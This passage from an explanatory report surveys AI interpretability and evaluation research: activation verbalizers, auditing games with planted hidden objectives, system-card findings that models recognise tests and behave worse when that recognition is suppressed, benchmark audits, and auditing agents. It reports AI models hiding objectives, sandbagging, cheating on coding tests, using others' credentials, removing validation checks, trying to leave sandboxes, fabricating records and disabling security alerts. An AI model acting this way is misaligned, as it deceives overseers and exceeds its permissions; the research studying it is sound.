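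The verbalizer's main weakness is that it makes things up. For a passage about Korean history, it named a source that the passage never mentions. Its claims about general themes were more often right than its claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers can check these claims against the text the model was reading, but they can't check claims about what the model wants or suspects in the same way. Those claims matter most for safety, and they deserve caution because the verbalizer is known to invent details.

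It isn't clear that more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. The difference may be due to their use of other models, including Qwen and Gemma. They also report that a richer training signal, based on a range of possible activations instead of a single one, reduces unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), the second of whom also worked on the original method, developed extensions that reduce false claims and let the system draw on several layers and text positions at once. But they found that extended training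 could worsen results on some tests.

An October experiment suggests why reconstruction is a weak safeguard against false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with rival accounts. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations, but in only 56% to 64% when the rivals were fluent texts with one, two or four false claims (chance is 50%). An explanation can therefore be informative about its activation and still be hard to distinguish from a version containing a false claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly argues that, in practice, a reconstruction score can be good even when the model itself is not sensitive to a particular claim.

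Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it suspects it is being tested. These "activation oracles" can make things up too, because the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

Both kinds of system take a lot of computing power. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after preliminary training. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so researchers have to choose which parts of a long session to examine.

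### Presence, cause and absence

Researchers can now often establish that a model represents a given concept at a given moment, and that the concept influenced a given output. The evidence is strongest when methods with different weaknesses agree. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that Anthropic had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which uses a quite different technique, also showed features for a number ending in 91 already active while the model was reading the problem.

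Showing that a model has no dangerous goal anywhere is much harder, because it means searching everything the model represents on every input it might receive. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal. Suppose also that the goal would be a single feature, as easy to find as any other, and that a dictionary contains 3% of all features, as in Amodei's rough figures for Claude 3 Sonnet. If a search of the dictionary finds nothing, the chance that the goal exists falls only to

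(0.1 × 0.97) / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9) = 0.097 / 0.997, or about 9.7%.

Even a method that finds such a goal half the time would leave the chance at about 5%. A real goal might be harder to find than the average feature if it rarely becomes active, or easier if it affects much of what the model does.

Larger dictionaries would improve these odds, but methods that rely on words might still miss some goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a model may hold information it can't put into language, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). A probe might find the trigger, but only if someone knew what to look for.

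Narrower negative claims are easier to establish. With a well-tested probe, a researcher can show that a specific concept, such as deceiving the user, stayed inactive throughout a particular set of conversations. The result is also evidence about other conversations, to the extent that they are similar.

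## Can interpretability serve as a safety test before release?

In April 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he found it unacceptable for people to have no idea how such systems work. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

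Amodei compared the test he wanted to a brain scan. Developers would examine a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. They would then adjust the training and scan the model again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models.

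His own forecast was less ambitious than the company's goal. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that AI was advancing too fast to leave even that much time. He also thought it was too early for governments to mandate scans, because nobody could yet say what a law should require of companies.

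### What the goal requires and where it stands

Amodei put no numbers on "reliably" or "most", but an example shows how demanding the goal is. Suppose a scan looks for 20 kinds of problem and wrongly reports each of them 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, a model with none of the problems would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false report. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 390 models for each kind of problem. The scan would also have to catch most real problems, and making it more sensitive to them would produce more false reports.

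The scan must also stay independent of training. Amodei argued that developers should treat it like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results, because the model might learn to pass the scan while keeping the problem. Even using the results to decide what to change in training makes the scan a little less reliable as a test each time. This is in tension with the repeated scans and treatments he envisions, since a developer who scans, retrains and rescans often enough will end up with a model selected for passing.

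Anthropic's published goals for 2026 were narrower. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic undertook to systematically assess Claude's behaviour by 1 October 2026, incorporating interpretability findings, and to check its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. On 19 October Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests, now included interpretability evidence. But it had done less testing on deliberately misaligned models than it intended, and it retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals work best.

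The roadmap has goals dated as late as July 2027, but none for detecting most model problems. Read strictly, "by 2027" means by the end of December 2026. Amodei still thinks the research matters. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he lists how well developers can look inside a model as one factor in whether people lose control of it.

### Finding a planted objective

The best-known trial of such a test is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. Developers often train a language model using scores from a second model, called a reward model, which has biases that the language model can exploit. One team trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting those biases and not to reveal it. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then had to work out what was wrong with the model.

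Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively.

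Internal inspection therefore helped some teams, but the game doesn't show that they needed it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the tools from that of the data, and the one failure suggests that the data mattered more. Developers normally have their own training data, so the winning teams' access was realistic for an internal audit. In a later game, auditors who could only converse with the models could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

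Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger trial. They chose 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers used a weaker method to train one model in each pair not to confess, and a stronger method for the other.

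An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times per model for each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| A tool that had the model continue many passages of raw text | 58.0% |
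| A tool that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that chose the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to the model's activations. Steering towards honesty did worse than ordinary chat because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. On one group of models, the investigator found the models' opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 by choosing the opening words.

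Some of the failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it faced. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have followed up this good clue. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect investigators to make better use of what the tools reveal as models improve. They did not test the Jacobian lens or natural language autoencoders, so the trial is a fair test of early-2026 tools used by a modestly capable auditor.

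### Interpretability in system cards

Real release decisions provide a different kind of evidence because nobody plants flaws in the models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. As training progressed, the researchers had noticed the model saying more often that it was being tested. It rarely did anything harmful when it said so, and they worried that it might also recognise tests without saying so.

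Researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, the features that had strengthened most included several for fake content, fictional content and machine-generated text. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns connected with recognising a test, which pushed the model towards treating its situation as real. Misaligned behaviour sometimes increased as a result, mostly because the model complied with harmful requests or went along with scenarios that invited misconduct. The size of the effect depended on the scenario and the pattern suppressed.

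Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Anthropic's earlier models Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some, but not all, of the model's apparent improvement over them. A tester who saw only behaviour could not have established this. The audit changed how Anthropic interpreted its results but gave no reason to withhold the model. The researchers also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, though they acknowledged that this search was far from conclusive.

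Anthropic repeated and extended this work in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, then studied whether suppressing that recognition changed its behaviour. With the recognition suppressed, the model behaved slightly worse. In Opus 4.7, which followed within days, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

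Interpretability methods helped explain misbehaviour in Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic reports that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This matters for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions may do little for a model that already knows it is breaking a rule. However, the misbehaviour was already visible without inspecting the model's internals.

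None of these findings seems to have changed Anthropic's overall verdict. The company did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" for Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the November rating but calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. It is hard to say what interpretability result would have changed such a judgement.

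Interpretability is also only part of the evidence for a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Three concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the training that the current models received. The fourth is the alignment assessment, which includes interpretability. Another Anthropic risk assessment listed its interpretability investigations, which it called "exploratory", after several other reasons to think the model couldn't undermine its tests.

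*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It also objects that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders, because the network that describes the activations starts out as a copy of the model under study.

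### The negative results at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task: detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the detector's training data. Linear probes can rely on irrelevant cues, so if a sparse autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should work better on unfamiliar requests.

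The sparse autoencoder did worse than ordinary probes, which performed very well even on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder specifically on conversations closed only about half the gap. According to Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, DeepMind made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority after finding that linear probes did better on practical tasks. In December 2025 the team went further, announcing a "pragmatic" approach. The team would stop aiming for a near-complete understanding of how a model works, focus on problems directly relevant to safety, and try the simplest method first.

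The result is partly good news for a release test, because probes take little compute and also use the model's internals. But a probe finds only what researchers have thought to label, and a scan for "most model problems" would also have to find problems that nobody has thought of. The comparison of versions of Sonnet 4.5 used an autoencoder to list what had changed without researchers having to name the changes in advance. DeepMind's experiment did not test that use, and the weak results in AuditBench are a better reason to doubt it.

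### An extra layer, or the wrong goal?

Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no one should expect interpretability to show with high confidence that a very capable model is not deceiving its developers. The methods leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and deception could occur in that part. He thought behavioural tests also had serious flaws, and concluded that developers should use both, with interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

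How much a safety test adds depends on whether it misses the same dangerous models as the other tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and internal inspection misses 60%. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If inspection also misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the two together still miss 30%, so inspection adds nothing. Both could miss the same model if its dangerous behaviour needs an unusual trigger that neither test includes.

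The work on Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence that behavioural tests and inspections can fail in different ways. A behavioural result is weaker if the model recognises the test, and the inspection measured that weakness. Rare misconduct might be another case. In the same card, Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts security flaws into code about one time in a million. An inspection might catch a persistent intention that the model rarely acts on, if the intention leaves some trace inside the model when it processes ordinary inputs.

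Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from the interaction of an enormous number of small parts, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out most of what makes it work. They think years of effort have produced few practical results, and they would rather work from the top down, studying and controlling the broad patterns in a model's activations that are associated with traits like honesty.

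The objection counts against trying to explain a model's mechanism completely, but much less against the scans developers have tried, which mostly don't attempt that. Probing for harmful intent and suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested both work with broad patterns, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest, and DeepMind's shift to a more pragmatic approach brought them closer still.

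Amodei responds to such doubts by arguing that partial progress in interpretability is useful, since each advance lets researchers diagnose more. That is a good reason to fund the work but a weaker defence of the 2027 goal, because detecting *most* problems requires wide coverage. Attribution graphs, the most mechanistic of the current methods, give no satisfying insight on most prompts, roughly as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

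### Planted flaws and natural ones

A developer needs to know how often a scan misses real problems before relying on it to clear a model. To measure this, researchers plant known problems in models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. They installed each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, and other researchers have shown that such training alters a small part of the model that is relatively easy to read. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely through the model.

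Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and nobody knows whether a model with a natural flaw would resist in the same way. In their trial, how a model acquired its flaw strongly affected the investigator's success rate. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

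Consider a regulator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour and will accept 5%. The audit finds nothing. If the model resembles the easiest group, on which the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.134) / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9) = 0.0134 / 0.9134, or about 1.5%.

If it resembles the hardest group, and the audit does as well as the average tool did there, the chance falls only to

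(0.1 × 0.778) / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) = 0.0778 / 0.9778, or about 8%.

Only the first figure would satisfy the regulator. Sheshadri and colleagues say no one knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, so the regulator can't tell which figure applies.

Developers could get evidence about natural flaws by recording their predictions in advance, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated releases. Before each release, a developer would list every problem that its scan reported. Months later, it would count how many of the problems discovered in use were on the list. The count would miss problems that nobody ever notices, which may be the ones that matter most.

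The count would also grow slowly. Suppose ten problems were discovered and the scan had flagged eight. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each problem would flag at least eight 5.5% of the time, so this record would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for concluding that the scan detects most problems. Because developers replace their flagship models every few months, the ten problems would probably come from several models, and the scan might have changed between them.

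## Is AI measurement becoming an established science?

Makers of thermometers and pressure gauges routinely calibrate their instruments. A developer could do the same for a scan of AI models by recording what it found in each model and checking months later whether it was right. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argued that people who test AI models need similarly rigorous habits, because a test that stops a release could cost a company a lot of money, and the company might contest the result in court.

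Apollo Research, which tests AI models, listed questions that a mature field can answer: whether a test measures the intended concept (validity), whether a rerun gives the same result (reliability), whether testers can quantify their uncertainty, and whether results from today's models predict what later ones will do. A mature field also has formal standards, so that two laboratories mean the same thing by a score. In January 2024 Apollo Research thought AI testing had little of this and called it "much more an art than a science".

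It compared the field with aviation in the early 20th century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950 the industry and governments began to agree on basic norms, and only after about 1960 did regulators enforce detailed standards based on statistics. In AI Evaluation Digest's *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), other evaluation researchers applauded the call but added comments on the field's history and on "reinventing the wheel". They have a point, at least about validity, because psychologists worked out long ago how to judge a test of something nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

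### Validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied those ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. They searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then reviewed. Almost every paper had a weakness in how it defined the ability it was testing, chose the tasks, scored the answers or interpreted the results.

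Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of validity. Many benchmark builders used whatever questions were easy to get. They give the example of a mathematics benchmark that borrows from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

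The review's own ratings are only moderately reliable. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities. But safety tests can go wrong in the same way. Business Standard reported in November 2026 on an Anthropic paper that criticises scoring models by how often they refuse harmful requests. A model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on such a test but fail a person who needed sympathy and directions to human help.

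### Audits that found faulty tests

A test can also target the right ability but grade the answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from a set of 1,699, with three engineers checking each one. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress.

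OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One problem's tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not request.

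That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest possible honest score was about 84%, and the leading models were much closer to the limit than they seemed. But every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, presumably because they were in its training data. Faulty marking made scores too low, memory may have made them too high, and nobody could say which error was larger.

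OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some faults helped the models, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks.

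FrontierMath, whose hardest tier GPT-6 Astra has since saturated, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

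These benchmarks measure general skill, but OpenAI uses its measurements of coding ability in decisions under its safety framework. For those decisions, as in uplift studies, the worse errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is. Tests of dangerous abilities, which fewer outsiders get to inspect, probably contain such errors too.

### Reliability and error bars

Small changes in how testers ask a question can also change the result. Apollo Research cites an experiment in which subtle format changes moved open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used an AI model to reword each harmful query in 25 ways without changing its meaning. The estimated chance of a harmful answer sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings, so a tester who tried only one could report a risk a hundred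 times too low.

Laboratories also sometimes run different versions of a test under the same name. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and Epoch used 484, mostly because some problems would not run properly on their computers. A model that solved 400 problems could therefore score 84% or 80%, depending on whether its developer left out 23 problems it would have failed. This four-point difference is most of the six points the best score had gained in half a year.

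Chance adds another error, which testers can at least calculate. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, a score of 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or roughly 46% to 74%. If a second model scores 70% on 50 tasks of its own, the interval for the difference runs from −9 to +29 points, so the second model might well be the weaker one.

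Testers would need about 370 tasks to narrow the confidence interval to five percentage points either side. This is practical for short questions but hardly for tasks that take an expert days. METR's enlarged set had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, and a model that solved three of them would have an interval of about 15% to 95%.

Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists both as best practice, and they take almost no extra work. Error bars don't account for faulty benchmark problems, though. A score of 80% on 500 problems has error bars of about 3.5 points either side, while the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified could have lowered scores by up to 16 points. Adding more problems with the same faults would shrink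 the error bars without correcting the score.

### Forecasting before training

The most useful measurement for a decision about training would be a forecast of what a model will be able to do before anyone builds it. Open Philanthropy wrote in its call for proposals that evaluations were closer to "snapshots" of current models than guides to future ones. The 2026 forecasts support this view. AISI expected that no model released that year would get through Zero Energy, but two did.

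Scoring may be part of the difficulty. Apollo Research points to a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the sudden jumps in ability reported by earlier researchers depend mainly on the choice of metric. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a model must get all of them right.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
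| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Counting completed steps lets researchers see improvement coming, as with The Last Ones, whereas counting only finished tasks makes it look like a sudden leap, as with Zero Energy. This is a good reason to give partial credit, and Open Philanthropy said it would prefer tests that do. But even with partial credit, forecasters still have to know which steps matter and whether failures on them are independent. Open Philanthropy listed as an open question whether anyone can predict how smoothly performance on a given task will improve.

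### Forecasting rare behaviour

Forecasters do better once a model exists. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would respond to the worst of many thousands of queries after testing only a few hundred. They estimated the probability p that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. This estimate is informative even when no harmful answer appears.

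They found that the highest probability grows in a regular way with the number of queries n:

−ln p ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.03% chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. Then −ln p is 8 for the smaller sample and 4 for the larger one, so it halves when the sample grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, which means a 14% chance, and 1 for the riskiest of 100,000, which means 37%.

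Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, some with only 100 test queries, 72% were. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more.

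The method assumes that real use involves the same kinds of queries as the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

A small test set may contain no example of a rare but risky kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in real use will include about a hundred. Extrapolating from common inputs can't predict these failures if the common inputs contain no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to fail more predictably. In a password game and a simulated maze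 with traps, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. They have not yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

More common misbehaviour is easier to forecast. Williams and colleagues simulated deployment to predict misbehaviour rates across three GPT-5 releases. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. Forecasts from public conversations were weaker but still useful, which matters for outside testers who have no access to a company's records. All these methods need the trained model, so they can inform its release but not the decision to train it.

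### Standards and their dates

Shared standards have come mostly from public testing institutes. Their international network was founded in November 2024 and held its first joint test that month. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The second test, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, covered agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and cyberattack (the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

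In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said in February that the meeting had produced a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests, and that NIST's own draft on benchmark practice was open for comment. The network published its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July, twenty months after the network began.

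Governments have also started to arrange more testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's site, notes that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for the US government to test frontier models. The post recommends balancing common tests with ones for particular languages and uses, testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, tailoring tests to each company's role, and developing tests through an open international process. These aims are sensible, but the post sets no deadlines and represents only its authors' opinions.

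AI testing has probably moved from the nascent to the maturing stage of Apollo Research's scheme over two and a half years, with informal agreement on good practice but little basis for a comprehensive law.

### A year or a decade

Some of this work can change decisions almost at once. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a set of tasks, and a new model solves 20 of 50. Its 40% score is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 54%, so the developer can't rule out that the model is past it. Acting on the upper end of the interval, as engineers often do, would trigger the safeguards, and a company could adopt that rule tomorrow. Within a year, companies could also start testing several wordings of each task and checking every task that models often fail.

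Repairing individual tests is quick too, but the benefit may not last. Epoch corrected FrontierMath about a month after its first notice, and the hardest tier was saturated three months later. SWE-bench Verified was eighteen months old when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark. Good procedures should be more useful than any single repair, since testers can reuse them on the next test.

Validating tests of dangerous abilities and forecasting those abilities before training will probably both take much longer. Open Philanthropy expected its grants to run from six months to two years, and at the current rate of releases even one such project would outlast several flagship models. Aviation took about forty years to get from its first agreed norms to enforced statistical standards. AI testers can borrow the statistics, so that part may take them far less time. But aircraft engineers could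 compare their predictions with a long record of accidents, while people who test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe have no such record.

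## Can AI systems do the evaluation and interpretability research fast enough?

Testing and inspecting AI models takes a lot of labour, such as writing problems, running experiments, reading transcripts and labelling features. If AI systems could do this work, the science might mature much faster than aviation did, and every new model would speed it up further. Researchers have already given parts of the work to AI systems, and an early attempt in interpretability dates from 2023.

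### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons, or single units, of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. GPT-4 received passages of text with a number for each token showing how strongly one neuron had responded to it, then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). To score the explanation, the researchers had a model predict the neuron's responses from the explanation alone and compared the predictions with the real responses.

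A made-up example shows how such a score can mislead. Suppose GPT-4 decides that a neuron responds to "words about rivers".

| Word | Actual response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| river | 8 | 10 |
| bank | 6 | 8 |
| loan | 5 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score looks good even though the explanation doesn't mention that the neuron also responds to words about money.

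Most of the real explanations did much worse. The Hackster article *Model Behavior* reports that GPT-4 explained only about 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, with high accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones. But scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when the researchers used a more capable model as the explainer. The improvement from a more capable explainer is early evidence that safety research may improve along with AI.

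A better explainer can't do much for a neuron that responds to a jumble of unrelated things, since no short description of it would be accurate. Sparse autoencoders gave the explainers features that each respond to more closely related things, and far more of them to label. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 1,250 working years to label the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody would attempt it without automation.

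### Agents that audit other models

Unlike a labelling model, which does one small job at a time, an auditing agent decides what to ask next. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, and an investigator agent carried out 50 investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. Anthropic was also preparing to release an evaluation agent for other developers.

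The same year, Anthropic researchers published Petri, an open-source auditing tool. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and an AI auditor plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model grades the transcript. Auditing one situation by hand might take a person a day of devising tests and reading transcripts, but a developer can run Petri on hundreds of situations overnight.

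The best figures for the success of such agents come from AuditBench, where an investigator using only ordinary chat found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. Repeated attempts aren't independent, because some models are much harder to audit than others, and an investigator that never thinks of the right question will miss the behaviour every time. Ten attempts would therefore find it less often than the 98.8% (1 − 0.645^10) expected if they were independent. Each attempt also produced ten guesses, so ten attempts would leave a developer with up to a hundred suspicions to check, most of them false.

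In December 2026 OpenAI described its adversarial auditing agents. According to Infobae, the company gives them a great deal of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user.

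These findings are useful to a developer because a person can read the transcript and confirm the misconduct, however the agent found it. But as РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the problems occur in real use. An audit that finds nothing may therefore mean that the problem is absent or that the auditors missed it, and a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability is ambiguous in the same way.

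Some failures are also hard to imagine in advance. One of OpenAI's internal agents disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it interpreted that instruction as including monitoring notifications. An auditor would have had to anticipate this misunderstanding or find it by chance.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

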